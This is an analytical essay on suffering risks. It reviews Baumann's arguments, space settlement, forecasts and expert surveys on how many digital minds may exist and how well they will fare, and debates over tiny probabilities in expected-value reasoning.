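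Baumann chose a case that went badly, so it can't show how often the pattern recurs. Other technologies have reduced suffering. Engines replaced working horses because they were cheaper and stronger, and this ended the hard labour of millions of animals, though their welfare had little to do with the decision. People were indifferent to the animals in both cases, but the outcomes differed because a chicken was the cheapest way to make chicken meat, while a horse was no longer the cheapest way to pull a cart. Whether future technology increases or reduces suffering may depend on whether the most profitable machines are sentient, which we can't learn from history.

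To estimate how often technologies that give people power over beings they care little about lead to mass suffering, we would need to list those technologies and count how many did. Baumann gives no such count, and says only that humanity's record with new technologies is mixed. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours names factory farming, slavery and wild-animal suffering as precedents in its profile of s-risks, but says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction.

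The precedents are even less informative about scale. Factory farming falls well short of Baumann's threshold for an s-risk, and its growth is limited because people can eat only so much. Faunalytics finds that the annual percentage increase in slaughter is already tending to shrink. Demand for computation may have no comparable limit, but there is no precedent for an industry whose product is a mind that anyone can copy.

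## Estimates and expert surveys of the possible scale

History has no example of suffering on an astronomical scale, so any estimate of its size has to come from physical limits, models or expert judgement. For space, Baumann starts with physical limits, citing 100 to 400 billion stars in the Milky Way and 100 to 200 billion galaxies in the observable universe. If every galaxy had as many stars as ours, the observable universe would contain 10 to 80 billion trillion stars.

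### Room in space and reasons to go

This total overstates how many stars anyone could settle. Most galaxies are smaller than the Milky Way, and because the universe's expansion is accelerating, most of those we can see are already out of reach, even at the speed of light. But the billionfold increase Baumann mentioned on the podcast would take only a billion settled systems, each with as many sentient beings as Earth, and a billion is at most 1% of the stars in our galaxy.

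The number of stars limits how many systems people could settle, but it doesn't indicate how many they will settle or whether doing so would be good or bad. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* uses the Milky Way's few hundred billion stars to argue for expansion, on the grounds that a single bird contains more happiness than everything we know of beyond Earth. Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* surveys the s-risks of settling the same stars.

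Baumann has become more doubtful that people will settle space. In the 2019 Center on Long-Term Risk version of his essay, he wrote that civilisation "will likely expand throughout the universe" once this is technically and economically viable. In *Thoughts on space colonisation* (2020), he likened space to Antarctica rather than the Americas. Europeans found the Americas about as hospitable as home and had strong motives to go, from religion to gold, yet settlement was slow and some colonies failed. Antarctica costs about as much to reach, but two centuries after its discovery it has only a few research stations. He adds that land isn't scarce on Earth, since there is unused land within 30 miles of central London.

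He names some developments that could change this. People might come to value creating as many happy beings as possible, or competition might push everyone to multiply. Advanced AI might also make other planets habitable at low cost, though in 2020 he suspected that this picture of the future was too idealised. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens that reason for doubt.

The comparison with Antarctica is also mostly about human comfort, and the cold and thin air that deter families wouldn't deter machines. Baumann expects that future AI systems may seek the matter and energy in space even if few people want to live there. He also thinks that spreading wild animals or artificial life forms could be much cheaper than settling humans. He concludes that the capacity to create suffering matters more than colonisation or the size of the human population. If so, the number of digital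 minds may indicate the scale of the risk better than the number of stars does.

### How many digital minds?

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many digital minds could exist by 2050. Shiller uses the term more loosely than Baumann does. A system qualifies, whether or not it is conscious, if it shows enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and flexible intelligence. This definition makes digital minds easier to count, but some or all of them may be incapable of suffering. Shiller also counts roles instead of machines, so one model that chats as a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred minds.

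His main method starts from demand. For each likely use, such as virtual friends, AI employees, household robots and game characters, he estimates when a workable product will appear, how many potential customers it has and how quickly they will adopt it. He then adds up the results.

| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
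| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

In his summary, Shiller says there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. That is well above his median estimate for 2030 but close to his median for 2035. His estimates for any given year span several orders of magnitude. The figures in the high column are probably somewhat too high, because they are based on every product reaching its upper limit at once.

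His other method estimates supply by multiplying the world's AI computing power by the share that goes to digital minds, then dividing by what each mind needs. If chip production grows moderately and digital minds get 0.01% of the computing power, it could support about 530 million of them in 2035. With faster growth and a 0.1% share, it could support nearly 14 billion. Both figures exceed the median demand for that year, so Shiller concludes that people's interest in digital minds and comfort with them will probably limit the number more than computing power will.

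Demand is a tighter limit than hardware if minds need little computation, but hardware could easily be the limit for very demanding minds. The supply figures use Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, to estimate how much computation a mind needs. Elsewhere, Shiller illustrates with a world that can perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050 and minds that each need 10¹⁸. Running the median 1.3 billion minds at once would then take 67 times the world's entire capacity. If each mind needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, it would take about 7%.

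Technological capability sets the maximum scale of suffering, but Shiller finds that the actual scale also depends on demand. Someone may want only one or two virtual friends, and Shiller assumes that each would be active for about six hours a week. The median forecast consists mostly of social products like these, so it depends on the size of the human population and people's habits, much as the number of farmed chickens does.

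The mean for 2050 is about nine times the median because of unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of AI workers or simulated people. Demand for companionship doesn't limit these uses. Simulated people would also run continuously and score highly on Shiller's traits, and he notes that some people might create them for malevolent purposes. These scenarios matter most for s-risks, and capability becomes more important again in them. Baumann made a similar point in 2020, writing that people are more likely to create extra sentient beings if the resources needed have no other use.

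Even so, the estimated numbers of digital minds in 2050 are far from astronomical. The median is a small fraction of the 32 billion chickens alive in 2024, and the high estimate is less than three times the number of chickens. Digital minds could cause an s-risk by then only if each could suffer vastly more than a chicken. Speed alone wouldn't be enough on Shiller's assumptions, since his fastest workers experience about ten subjective years per calendar year. The larger danger would come from growth after 2050, which his model doesn't cover.

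### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The survey defined digital minds as systems that really have subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human (how much a being can be benefited or harmed). The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050.

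Survey participants also estimated how fast the number of digital minds would grow, assuming that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median probability they gave for any digital mind by then was only 40%. On the survey's assumption, the median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a million humans within two years of the first, a billion within five years and a trillion within ten. The main reason was that software is easy to copy, so a company able to run one digital mind could probably run many.

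The averages are much longer than the medians because a few participants expected very slow growth. Even without those who answered "never", the mean time to reach a billion humans' worth was 89 years. One participant pointed out that assuming digital minds arrive by 2040 also favours fast growth, because they are presumably easy to make in a world where they arrive by then.

The trillion figure is hard to reconcile with Shiller's illustration. A trillion minds that each needed as much computing as a human brain would take 10²⁷ operations per second, fifty times the capacity he supposes for 2050. More efficient software could close the gap, as could minds with much greater welfare capacity than humans. Participants expected AI to speed up progress in both hardware and software, but they doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would matter much in the first ten years.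 Their median estimate of such minds' share of total welfare was 7.5%.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who find such minds plausible or important. Specialists in digital minds gave a median probability of about 50% for 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%. A larger survey they cite, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, is somewhat reassuring about timing, because both AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the median year by which an AI with subjective experience is 50% likely. That survey doesn't provide a similar check on the growth forecasts, and neither does Shiller's 2026 model, because it counts a broader class of systems.

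Participants were mildly optimistic about the welfare of digital minds. Their median forecast for overall welfare ten years after the first digital mind was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), though 20% expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design minds to enjoy their work, or find that happy minds were more productive. Pessimists worried about painful training, dull tasks and owners who treated conscious systems as tools.

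Overall welfare can be positive even if there is enormous suffering, because good lives can outweigh bad ones without making them less bad. Suppose digital minds had the welfare capacity of a trillion humans, and 99% were happy and 1% miserable. The balance would be strongly positive, but the misery would equal that of ten billion people, more than are alive today. Respondents were also asked about welfare "in expectation", so someone who thought a wonderful outcome likely and a horrific one possible could reasonably have answered 5.

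Other answers in the survey support Baumann's concern about neglect. The median participant expected people to create only 37% of digital minds intentionally, though opinions were sharply divided. Participants also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could be harmed.

### How likely is an s-risk?

Neither Shiller nor Caviola and Saad estimate the probability of an s-risk. According to Rozas, Baumann's book puts it at no lower than one in a thousand, a figure based on judgement rather than a model. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* says that nobody can calculate a precise probability, but argues that it isn't negligible because s-risks could come about in many different ways.

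If ten independent paths to catastrophe each had a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost exactly one in a thousand. But the paths aren't fully independent, because most require civilisation to survive and develop advanced technology, and indifferent values would make several more likely at once. If the dangers tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than this calculation gives.

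Estimates also depend on what counts as an s-risk. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has ever seen, especially if there are many more individuals. It considers outcomes worse than human extinction much less likely than extinction itself. This is consistent with Baumann's figure, since if extinction had a 5% chance, an outcome with a 0.1% chance would be fifty times less likely. Baumann could also count a mostly happy galaxy with a vast miserable minority as an s-risk, even though it might not be worse than extinction.

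Baumann argues for prioritizing s-risks because of their expected size. If an s-risk would involve 10,000 times as much suffering as exists today and had a one in a thousand chance of happening, its expected size would be ten times today's suffering. It would then deserve more attention than all present suffering, if people could reduce both equally well. If the chance were one in a million, the expected size would be only a hundredth of today's suffering. The argument therefore depends on how small the probability is, which nobody can measure for an unprecedented event.

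### When tiny probabilities take over

At a probability of one in a billion, the expected size of the same harm falls to a hundred-thousandth of today's suffering. But anyone can make the expected size large again by imagining a larger harm. A harm a billion billion times today's suffering would have an expected size a billion times today's, and the universe has enough stars to make such a harm imaginable. Rozas objects to this reasoning as fanaticism, because it makes a bad enough outcome the top priority at any probability above zero.

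Rozas says Baumann accepts this implication and overlooks the problem throughout the book. He also concedes that nobody has a good alternative to expected-value theory that avoids it. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas show that giving up the theory wouldn't remove the difficulty. Theories that aren't reckless about tiny probabilities are generally timid, meaning they let people pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. One could instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any choice of threshold seems arbitrary.

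Outside the book, Baumann replied in 2017 that people often dismiss an argument as a bet on tiny probabilities when the probabilities aren't tiny. This is a good reply if the probability is about one in a thousand, since people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, is more cautious, and says there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling into bets on tiny probabilities.

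Baumann also doubts that the far future matters many orders of magnitude more than the present, because a larger future would have more people shaping it. If a civilisation had a million times as many beings and decision-makers, the stakes would be a million times higher, but each person's average influence would be a million times smaller. These effects might cancel out exactly, though Baumann sees a reason to think they don't, since people alive today can influence their descendants but not the reverse. He concludes that work on s-risks is valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

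Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* asks how much of the total the very worst futures account for. He suggests modelling future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well people cooperate and what they value. This produces a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are fairly small and a few are enormous. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the amount of suffering. A larger σ means that more of the expected suffering comes from the worst futures:

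| σ | Share of expected suffering from the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |

Advanced technology probably widens the range of possible amounts of future suffering, because it makes much larger catastrophes possible without ruling out futures with little suffering. Baumann is unsure whether the possible outcomes span more than about six orders of magnitude, and he finds only moderate support for focusing on the worst ones.

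But six orders of magnitude is already a very wide range. If it covers 99.7% of possible futures, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1% account for roughly half of all expected suffering. If it covers only 95%, σ is about 3.5 and their share is nearly 90%. To defend a moderate focus on the worst cases, Baumann would need either a narrower range or his separate argument about what people can change. The worst futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there, so the same effort might do more good in less extreme ones.
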